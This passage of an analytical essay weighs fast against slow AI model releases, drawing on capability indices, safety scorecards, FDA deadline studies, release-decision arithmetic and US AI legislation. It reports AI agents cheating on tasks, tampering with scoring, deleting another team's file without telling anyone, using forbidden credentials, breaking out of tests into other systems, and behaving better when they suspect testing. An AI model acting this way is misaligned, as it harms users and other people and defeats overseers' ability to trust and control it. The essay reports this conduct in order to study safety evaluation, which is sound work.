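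The commenter on Altman's statement replied more generally that if the fear is that developers cannot iterate in the usual way, it is reasonable to work on making iteration possible, since the alternative is to solve everything from first principles. But making iteration possible requires better ways to detect faults, which a release schedule doesn't provide. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

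### How large the real steps are

The case for iterative deployment assumes that capability grows in small steps, which recent evidence only partly supports. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth can speed up while steps stay small if the steps come more often, but some individual steps have been large. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was one of them. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of extra progress in a single model.

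Anthropic published much more of this history in December, in the paper on pacing by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the paper, gives the figures for individual models. The middle column shows pretraining loss, where lower is better. The two companies measure loss on different data, so it is comparable only between models from the same company.

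| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each new Fable model gained nearly five points. That is about four months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, so it is not a small batch. The unreleased November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or six months of progress at the old rate. If Anthropic releases it in one step, the public will get a larger jump than in either of the last two Fable updates, even though Anthropic's staff reached that level through intermediate models. The size of a step can therefore differ between the public and a lab's staff, and frequent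 public releases are weak evidence about the steps inside a lab.

The table also shows why people disagree about whether progress is smooth. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely moved while the index rose by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for good results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The analysis was done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. 机器之心 reports that METR did not see the capability index speed up to the same degree. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster fall in loss is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that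 it measured the loss on a small amount of data.

A model could gain abilities suddenly even if its loss falls smoothly, because on some tasks it does no better than guessing until its loss drops below a certain point. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of decline, the loss would take two and a half to four months to fall from there to that range.

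It is also unclear what counts as a "small" step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A rise from 170 to 175 on an index might be a much larger or smaller real change than a rise from 130 to 135. This undermines any attempt to measure q in the step model, because the result depends on the scale. If a researcher replaces the capability scale with its square root, a risk that rose in proportion to step size now rises with its square, and splitting the gain appears to help when it didn't before. Researchers therefore can't settle whether smaller steps are safer by fitting such a curve to benchmark scores, and would have to look at what went wrong after larger and smaller changes.

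### Choosing a limit for the steps

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes common limits that would put the small-step argument into practice. The limits would allow further reductions in loss only after a monitoring milestone is met, so the time between steps would depend on learning rather than on a fixed release schedule.

Kaplan accepts the aim but sees three problems with using loss as the limit. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, so a cap could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. It is also easy to manipulate, because customers don't pay for low loss and a lab would give up almost nothing by making its figure look worse. And a cap might push labs towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

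Kaplan's evidence that this would be less safe comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. According to 机器之心, their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Both companies also have an interest in the outcome, because the choice of measure affects which company's next model a limit would stop first.

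Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game a loss limit. In their example, a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so any text containing a Z makes its measured loss infinite. They would still adopt the limit, with competent auditors to look for subtler tricks, because it would slow progress and give companies a standard to improve. They would prefer to limit research into better training methods too, which would also reduce the overhang.

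Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capability measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei has also proposed a waiting period during which a lab would not use a newly trained frontier model for AI research. The wait addresses the step before release, when a stronger model starts helping to build its successor.

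Outsiders can't yet check most of these measures. AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of that finding, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could test internal models before the public knows they exist.

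## Direct evidence from AI labs and from drug approval deadlines

A direct test of the argument would check whether faster AI labs have fewer safety failures. DORA could compare thousands of software teams, but there are only about ten frontier labs, and they don't publish comparable failure rates. The nearest substitutes are release dates and two outside scorecards.

### Release dates and safety scores

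Release dates give a rough idea of speed. OpenAI launched at least six numbered models between November 2025 and November 2026, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2. Anthropic launched at least seven between February and November 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2. The security startup Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on three Google models dated 10, 12 and 18 November 2026.

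These counts show that all three labs release often, but not which is fastest. A lab can sell three sizes of a model under different names, so one model can count as three releases. The counts also leave out updates to existing models, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

One of Gray Swan's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. A model counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

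The second scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table also includes cheating rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

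| Developer | Safety Index grade (score) | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic release often and lead both rankings, which fits the claim that fast labs are safer. But Google also releases often, and its models range from fairly honest to the worst in the test. How often Google releases models can't explain why one of them cheats eight times as often as another, so the model's size, generation or training must matter more.

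There are also too few labs for a statistical test. With five labs, a ranking by speed and a ranking by safety would have to match perfectly to pass the usual two-sided test of significance. If two neighbours in one ranking swapped places, the result would no longer be significant. Even a perfect match would be inconclusive, because the richest labs can afford both more releases and more safety staff.

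A model's good behaviour may also speed up its release. A lab can release a new model on time if it does well in safety tests, but has a reason to wait if it does badly. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's behaviour had got worse. Gray Swan's tracker covers only released models, which is reasonable for a guide to products on sale, but it leaves out scrapped models and therefore some of the failures that a fast lab produces.

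### What the scores leave out

Most of the Safety Index concerns what companies promise, publish and plan. Nine of its 37 indicators cover current harms, and ten cover information sharing. Good policies probably help, but a company could write an excellent safety framework and still release a harmful model. No company scored above D+ in the domain closest to capability risk, which the institute calls existential safety.

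Eight of the nine companies in the index also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and only Meta improved its score between December and July. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. This counts against the idea that safety practices improve automatically as capabilities advance. But Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01, and the institute raised the number of indicators from 35 to 37, so small changes in score mean little.

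Gray Swan's cheating rate is closer to a failure rate, but it is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A user whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating far more often than 0.8% of the time.

The average also doesn't show how much harm the cheating could do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays constant. More capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

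Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, the warnings increased cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same family of tasks.

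A gap as wide as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 in a single test is probably real, but rates from different tests are not comparable. NIST, the standards agency, says its figures are what its detection tool found, not an absolute claim about any model. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

The tracker also measures how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons break through a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Few attackers would stop after one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a lab may ban the user long before the fiftieth. Still, a safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt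 may only slow down a persistent attacker. The break rate also doesn't measure how useful the answer would be to someone building a weapon, which determines how large the risk is.

### Incidents outside the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic score best on the scorecards, but a ranking by known break-ins would put them near the bottom. Both had agents break out of tests and into other companies' systems, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

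That ranking would be unfair, because it would penalise labs for searching and for publishing what they found. Anthropic found its four cases by going through its own records, and a lab that never looked would report none. More capable models may also succeed at break-ins where weaker ones would fail.

User complaints depend less on the labs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking, with some reports in several categories. It rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

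Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. If one lab's agents do ten times as much work as another's, they will draw about ten times as many complaints even if they are equally reliable. The categories are still useful because they show that most of these complaints concern agents that did more than they were asked or did something else unwanted, so a lab could reduce narrow cheating on tests and still receive most of the complaints.

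### Successive models from one lab

Comparing a lab's newer models with its older ones removes some of the effect of differences between labs. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 on tests of Anthropic's models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the models could reach credentials and files they weren't supposed to use. Claude Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Another recent model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

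A model's successor can therefore behave much better within months, at least in tests. It is harder to say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

One OpenAI release changed in the opposite direction. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether models given a hacking exercise would attack targets outside it. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the tests measured what the model attempted, not what the public product would have allowed. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, but the two organisations ran different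 tests, so the results don't show that OpenAI had fixed the earlier problem.

Neither example isolates the effect of release frequency. Anthropic may have learned from Mythos 5's failures and corrected them in the next version, as advocates of fast iteration would expect. But its researchers also had several more months to work on safety, which they would have had even if the company had released nothing in between. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar models developed over the same period on different release schedules.

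### Safety scores that rise with capability

A rising safety score may also reflect general capability rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Many safety scores rose as models became more capable, so a lab could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Scores on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks worsened as capability rose, because a model that knows more biology and chemistry also knows more that could help someone make a weapon.

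That study tested models that are now old. Newer benchmarks more often measure what agents do, but they can have the same problem. A capable agent may cheat less because it can complete more tasks honestly, so its low cheating score is weak evidence of what it would do when stuck. However, GPT-6 Astra's results show that greater capability doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

Misbehaviour can also raise capability scores. In the ordinary condition of Kouremetis's experiment, models appeared to pass 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A researcher who plotted cheating against the uncorrected pass rate might conclude that capability causes cheating, even though cheating had raised the pass rate.

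A lab can train a model that contains more hazardous information about pathogens and also make its filters harder to get past. The product is then safer for ordinary release, but the consequences would be worse if the model were stolen or released openly. A single safety score would combine these two changes and could hide the one that matters for a particular decision.

### Less time for testing

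Capable models may need longer tests if they are harder to assess. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months and discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

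Both accounts could be true. Automation can run thousands of known tests overnight, so calendar time is a poor measure of thoroughness. But GPT-4's testers needed time to think of problems nobody had yet written a test for. A lab that replaces two months of exploration with two days of automated tests may check more cases and still miss a new kind of danger.

Evidence from 2026 shows that responsible AI work and safety testing are also under strain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that work on responsible AI is growing, with more safety benchmarks, company policies and government institutes, but isn't keeping up with deployment. AISI still had its riskiest tests on hold after the July incident when it examined GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated settings.

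The Financial Times reported how much time was allowed for testing, but it didn't compare later failures in models tested briefly with those in models tested for longer. Researchers have come closer to making that comparison in drug regulation, because they can follow hundreds of products for years after approval.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A medicine can harm patients even when it is made exactly as intended, so its risks resemble AI capability risks more closely than a web page's do. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency had to review nine in ten applications within six months for urgent drugs and twelve months for others, with the twelve-month limit shortened to ten in 1997. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

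Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They looked for severe safety problems after approval, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. They first reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

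The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter replied with a 151-page memo and the raw data. He conceded that his team had omitted four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The ratio between the two rates fell from nearly 5 to 3, but the difference remained about ten percentage points. The percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings had a large effect on the ratio.

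In a larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) began by showing that the deadlines changed the agency's behaviour. Urgent drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such surge for drugs submitted before the 1992 law.

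The team then followed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens in the last stage of review, when the agency should be settling the label and the plan for managing risks.

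### The challenge to the drug evidence

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors, and obvious confounders that the original study left out. After correcting for both, they found that the link between time pressure and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

The most plausible confounder is case difficulty. Reviewers can approve a simple, clearly safe drug early but need until the deadline for a doubtful one. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, add that most of the easily quantified information in a review didn't predict later problems, so more time with the same data might not have prevented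 them. That argument is weaker if rushing mainly affects discussion and labelling, which are hard to quantify.

Other researchers have found a similar but smaller pattern. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that, among 222 treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.90 times the rate of safety events of the rest. Yet treatments reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. Quick reviews probably went to easier cases, much as skilled software teams release quickly because they have fewer problems to solve.

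Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, reduced the problem of difficult cases by studying informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, which have no obvious connection with how hard a drug is to assess. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, about two and a half times the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

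Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, drugs approved at the end of the year had about twice as many. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to reach reviewers that month. The main weakness is that popular drugs get more reports, although the researchers also checked the American results against data on how widely people used each drug.

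This makes rushing a more convincing explanation than the 2008 study could on its own, but it doesn't show that faster approval does more harm than good overall. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner. Some haste could even help if regulators are usually too cautious.

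### How far the comparison reaches

The drug studies separate two things that "speed" can mean. A fixed date can make reviewers cut their work short, and the evidence for harm from that is fairly good, though disputed. The evidence against faster review in general is much weaker. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. (Nardinelli, an FDA official, worked on this paper as well as both of Schick's, so the three aren't fully independent.)

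The FDA used the fees to hire more reviewers, and the number of staff in its drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Review capacity matters here, as it does with AI coding tools. An AI lab that halved its testing time would need twice the testing staff to put in the same hours of work.

AI labs face fixed dates, such as developer events and rivals' launches. The drug evidence is a reason to look closely at a model that a lab approves the night before such an event. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its own event, which shows that a lab can resist deadline pressure.

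The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI labs. A drug has usually been through years of human trials by the time the FDA reviews it, and the reviewers have no financial stake in its success. Labs test their own models, choose their own release dates and earn money from the release, so a deadline might distort their decisions more. But a lab can correct a filter within hours, while doctors may take months to notice that a drug is harming patients.

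Drug regulators also have systems for collecting reports of harm, and none of these studies would have been possible without them. Misuse of a model produces few such reports, so the comparison works best for harms that users can recognise and report.

The drug approval studies concern the last weeks before a decision on a product that already exists, so they bear on how a lab should test and release a finished model. They don't cover how fast chemists invent more powerful drugs, and they provide no estimate of the risk from building the next model sooner.

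## How to decide the pace of a particular release

A lab can have good reasons to release some changes every week and hold others for a month. It should choose the pace of each release before it announces a launch date, so that the date doesn't cut the testing short. Six steps lead to a decision:

1. Say what changes: product code, safeguards, the model's behaviour or its capability. If a release combines several of these, the most dangerous one sets the pace. Loosening a filter counts as a capability change because it gives users abilities the model already had.
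2. Ask whether a failure would show, how soon, and whether the lab could undo it.
3. Estimate the harm from each failure and the number of failures, as well as the failure rate.
4. Compare the hours of checking that the releases need with the hours the staff have.
5. Choose continuous release, staged access, a fixed evaluation period or no release.
6. Write down, before testing begins, which result would slow or stop the release and who makes that decision.

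The third step should consider the number and severity of incidents as well as the failure rate. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. It found that 1.6% of changes caused an incident, for a total of 13,767 incidents. Changes that firms classed as major failed more than twice as often, at 3.8%, but caused only 2,600 of those incidents. A manager who looked only at failure rates would concentrate on major changes and overlook four-fifths of the incidents. Severity matters too, since only 14% of the incidents affected customers.

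The answers to the first four steps usually point to one of the paces in the fifth:

| Situation | Pace |
|---|---|
| Faults show within hours, do little harm and can be reversed | Continuous release |
| Faults may take days or weeks to show, but a small trial limits the harm | Staged access |
| Harm could be hidden or permanent, but tests have a good chance of revealing the danger first | Fixed evaluation period |
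| Tests can't bring the risk down to a level the lab has said it will accept | No release |

### A weekly safeguard update

Suppose a lab runs a filter that blocks requests for help with scams. Attackers find two new ways past it each week and use each one 30 times a day until the next update. But one in 100 updates opens a new gap, which attackers use 500 times a day until the next update. One in 25 updates wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests.

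The service handles 10 million requests a day, and the lab tries each update on 5% of them first. If engineers notice and reverse an overblocking fault within two hours, it stops about 417 legitimate requests. Over a year, the expected totals are:

| | Weekly updates | Updates every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through gaps that attackers find | 10,920 | 43,680 |
| Misuse through gaps that updates open | 1,820 | 1,820 |
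| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 867 | 217 |

The weekly schedule prevents 32,760 misuses but results in 650 more blocked requests. The middle row is the same for both schedules because weekly updates open four times as many gaps, but each lasts a quarter as long.

If each update takes 25 hours to check and the team has 40 hours a week for checking, it can release weekly. Releasing daily would take 175 hours of checking a week. Without more staff or better automation, the team would have to test each update much less.

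The lab could decide in advance to halt an update if the share of blocked requests rises by more than 0.2 percentage points during the trial, or if an attack that an earlier version blocked gets through. The trial handles about 20,800 requests an hour, enough to reveal the overblocking fault quickly.

Anthropic (2026) records its plans for this kind of work, first published in 2024. Under these plans, staff would quickly retrain a filter on newly discovered attacks and test it before deploying it. If they couldn't fix a gap immediately, they could change the model's instructions in the meantime.

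### A model near a cyber threshold

The same lab has also trained a new model. The lab's framework restricts access to any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 20% of attempts. The new model succeeds in 5 of 40 attempts, or 12.5%.

That looks like a pass, but 40 attempts are too few to be confident, because the 95% range for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 27%. With 160 attempts and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 8% to 19%, putting its upper end just below the threshold. If each extra attempt takes five hours of staff time, the other 120 would take 600 hours, or four weeks for a team with 150 hours a week.

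The lab can roughly estimate whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold, and expects $2 billion of harm if it releases such a model to everyone. The expected harm is then $200 million. If four more weeks of testing have an 80% chance of revealing the danger, they prevent $160 million of that expected harm. If each week of delay costs $10 million in lost sales, the wait costs $40 million. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is above 2.5%.

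Most of that harm would fall on other people. If the lab counted only the 5% it would bear itself, it would wait only if the chance of danger were above 50%. Labs that apply the same arithmetic to the same test results can therefore reach opposite decisions, so a regulator has a reason to care whose losses a lab counts.

Before the extra tests begin, the lab writes down what it will do for each of three outcomes. If the whole range around the measured rate is below 20%, it will release the model generally with misuse filters. If the measured rate is 20% or higher, it will give access only to vetted defenders. If the measured rate is below 20% but the range extends to 20% or above, the defenders will keep their access while testing continues. Without such a rule, staff who had already planned a launch could easily decide that 12.5% was low enough to release the model.

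More attempts don't help if testers fail to draw out the model's best performance, a task called elicitation. After finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The longer interval gives testers more time, but a model can also gain more ability between tests.

The filter team can ship four updates while the model's release is on hold. A bad filter update blocks a few hundred requests and the disruption ends in two hours, but attackers keep whatever they learn from a model that the lab shouldn't have released.

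### DORA's finding on outside approval

The lab's own staff or outsiders could do the extra testing. DORA found that approval by an external board slows delivery without reducing failures, which seems to count against using outsiders.

The finding goes back to the volunteer survey that Puppet Labs ran in December 2013 for its 2014 report. Throughput was much lower where an external body had to approve deployments. Recovery times were no different, and external approval had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Teams whose members reviewed one another's code performed better.

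The result on failures is weak evidence because no practice correlated strongly with the failure rate that year. The survey supports automated testing as little as it supports approval boards, and few people would conclude that testing is useless.

Forsgren and colleagues returned to the question in DORA's 2019 report. Respondents whose organisations had a formal approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But DORA's groups mostly reflect speed, so slow approval helps to put an organisation in the low group by definition. The results on failures are more useful. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes, and some support for a way it could cause more: approvals delay releases, changes pile up, and larger batches are more likely to fail.

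DORA's questions reveal little about what approval boards do. DORA now measures approval by asking how strongly people agree with two statements, one about sign-off by a senior manager and one about approval by an external body. People would give the same answers whether the board runs its own tests or glances at a form.

Organisations also add approvals after things go wrong, as DORA itself points out. If a board cuts one company's failure rate from 30% to 20%, and another company has always had a rate of 20% without a board, a survey will show no difference between them, even though the board reduced failures at the first company.

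Still, the FCA's records give a reason to doubt how well many boards screen changes. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected no changes in 2019. But engineers may prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will examine it, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is failing. The FCA also found that firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had more successful changes.

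Forrester's *The New Change Management* makes a similar distinction. It found no link between sending every change to a board and the change failure rate, but a strong link between effective change management and keeping services available.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also supports extra scrutiny for some changes. It warns against "treating all changes equally" and advises teams to flag high-risk changes for closer examination. It also leaves boards a role in decisions that weigh time to market against business risk. Whether to release a dangerous model is such a decision, so DORA's advice is consistent with reviewing a few models slowly and everything else quickly.

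### What would show that outside evaluation works

An evaluator can produce new evidence about a model, while a typical board only judges the evidence that a team gives it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

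Waiting also affects a model release differently from an ordinary software release. Software changes pile up between meetings of the board that approves them, but a finished model doesn't grow while evaluators test it. The lab may, however, be training its successor in the meantime.

So neither DORA's finding nor these differences settle whether such evaluations are worthwhile. Better evidence would come from testing the evaluators. A lab could hide a dangerous ability in each of 20 models and count how many of these abilities the evaluators find. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and evaluators never raise a false alarm. If they find 18 of the 20 hidden abilities, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If they find only five, it lowers the chance to about 8%, a reduction that hardly justifies a month's delay.

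Real releases can also provide evidence about outside evaluation. The case for it would be stronger if outsiders regularly found dangers that labs had missed, and labs changed their plans as a result. It would be weaker if evaluators approved nearly everything and users later found abilities the evaluators had missed, or if evaluators' findings routinely arrived after release. Models that recognise tests also weaken the case for both outside and internal evaluation.

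Outside review already happens, but the public can't examine much of the evidence and has to trust the reviewer's judgement about it. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted information. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review, which is far more than a change board usually sees.

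### What triggers a review

Labs' frameworks specify which capabilities require more safeguards, but they differ on what a lab does once a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace.

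Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains several triggers:

- The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, but not for each release.
- It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- For an internal model, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.
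- It requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A trust that helps to oversee the company can also request a review.

Outside reviewers get 30 days to comment, but Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when the company recognises the risk, which may be long after staff start using the model.

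The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. It has none for hacking, so a model like the one in the example would trigger an analysis only if it were significantly more capable in general. OpenAI's framework includes a hacking threshold, which the company used when it slowed the release of Astra.

One of Anthropic's thresholds can apply if the pace of progress in AI capabilities doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. The doubled pace of development that AP reported doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because the policy's baseline is the progress the company has seen, and would expect, without a significant contribution from AI.

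American laws in force by December 2026 mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Neither law requires a lab to get state approval before a release.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

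| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
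| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on capability growth |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a change board, but Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors hired that quickly will need time to learn how a lab works, so an early report that finds no problems should be given little weight.

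The FRONTIER Act has changed since July and now leaves stronger state laws in place. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, with independent audits and duties that depend on a developer's size. Amodei has proposed legislating both testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Tests before release can't prevent this alone, since a lab may use a model for research long before releasing it.

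### Ways to defeat the procedure

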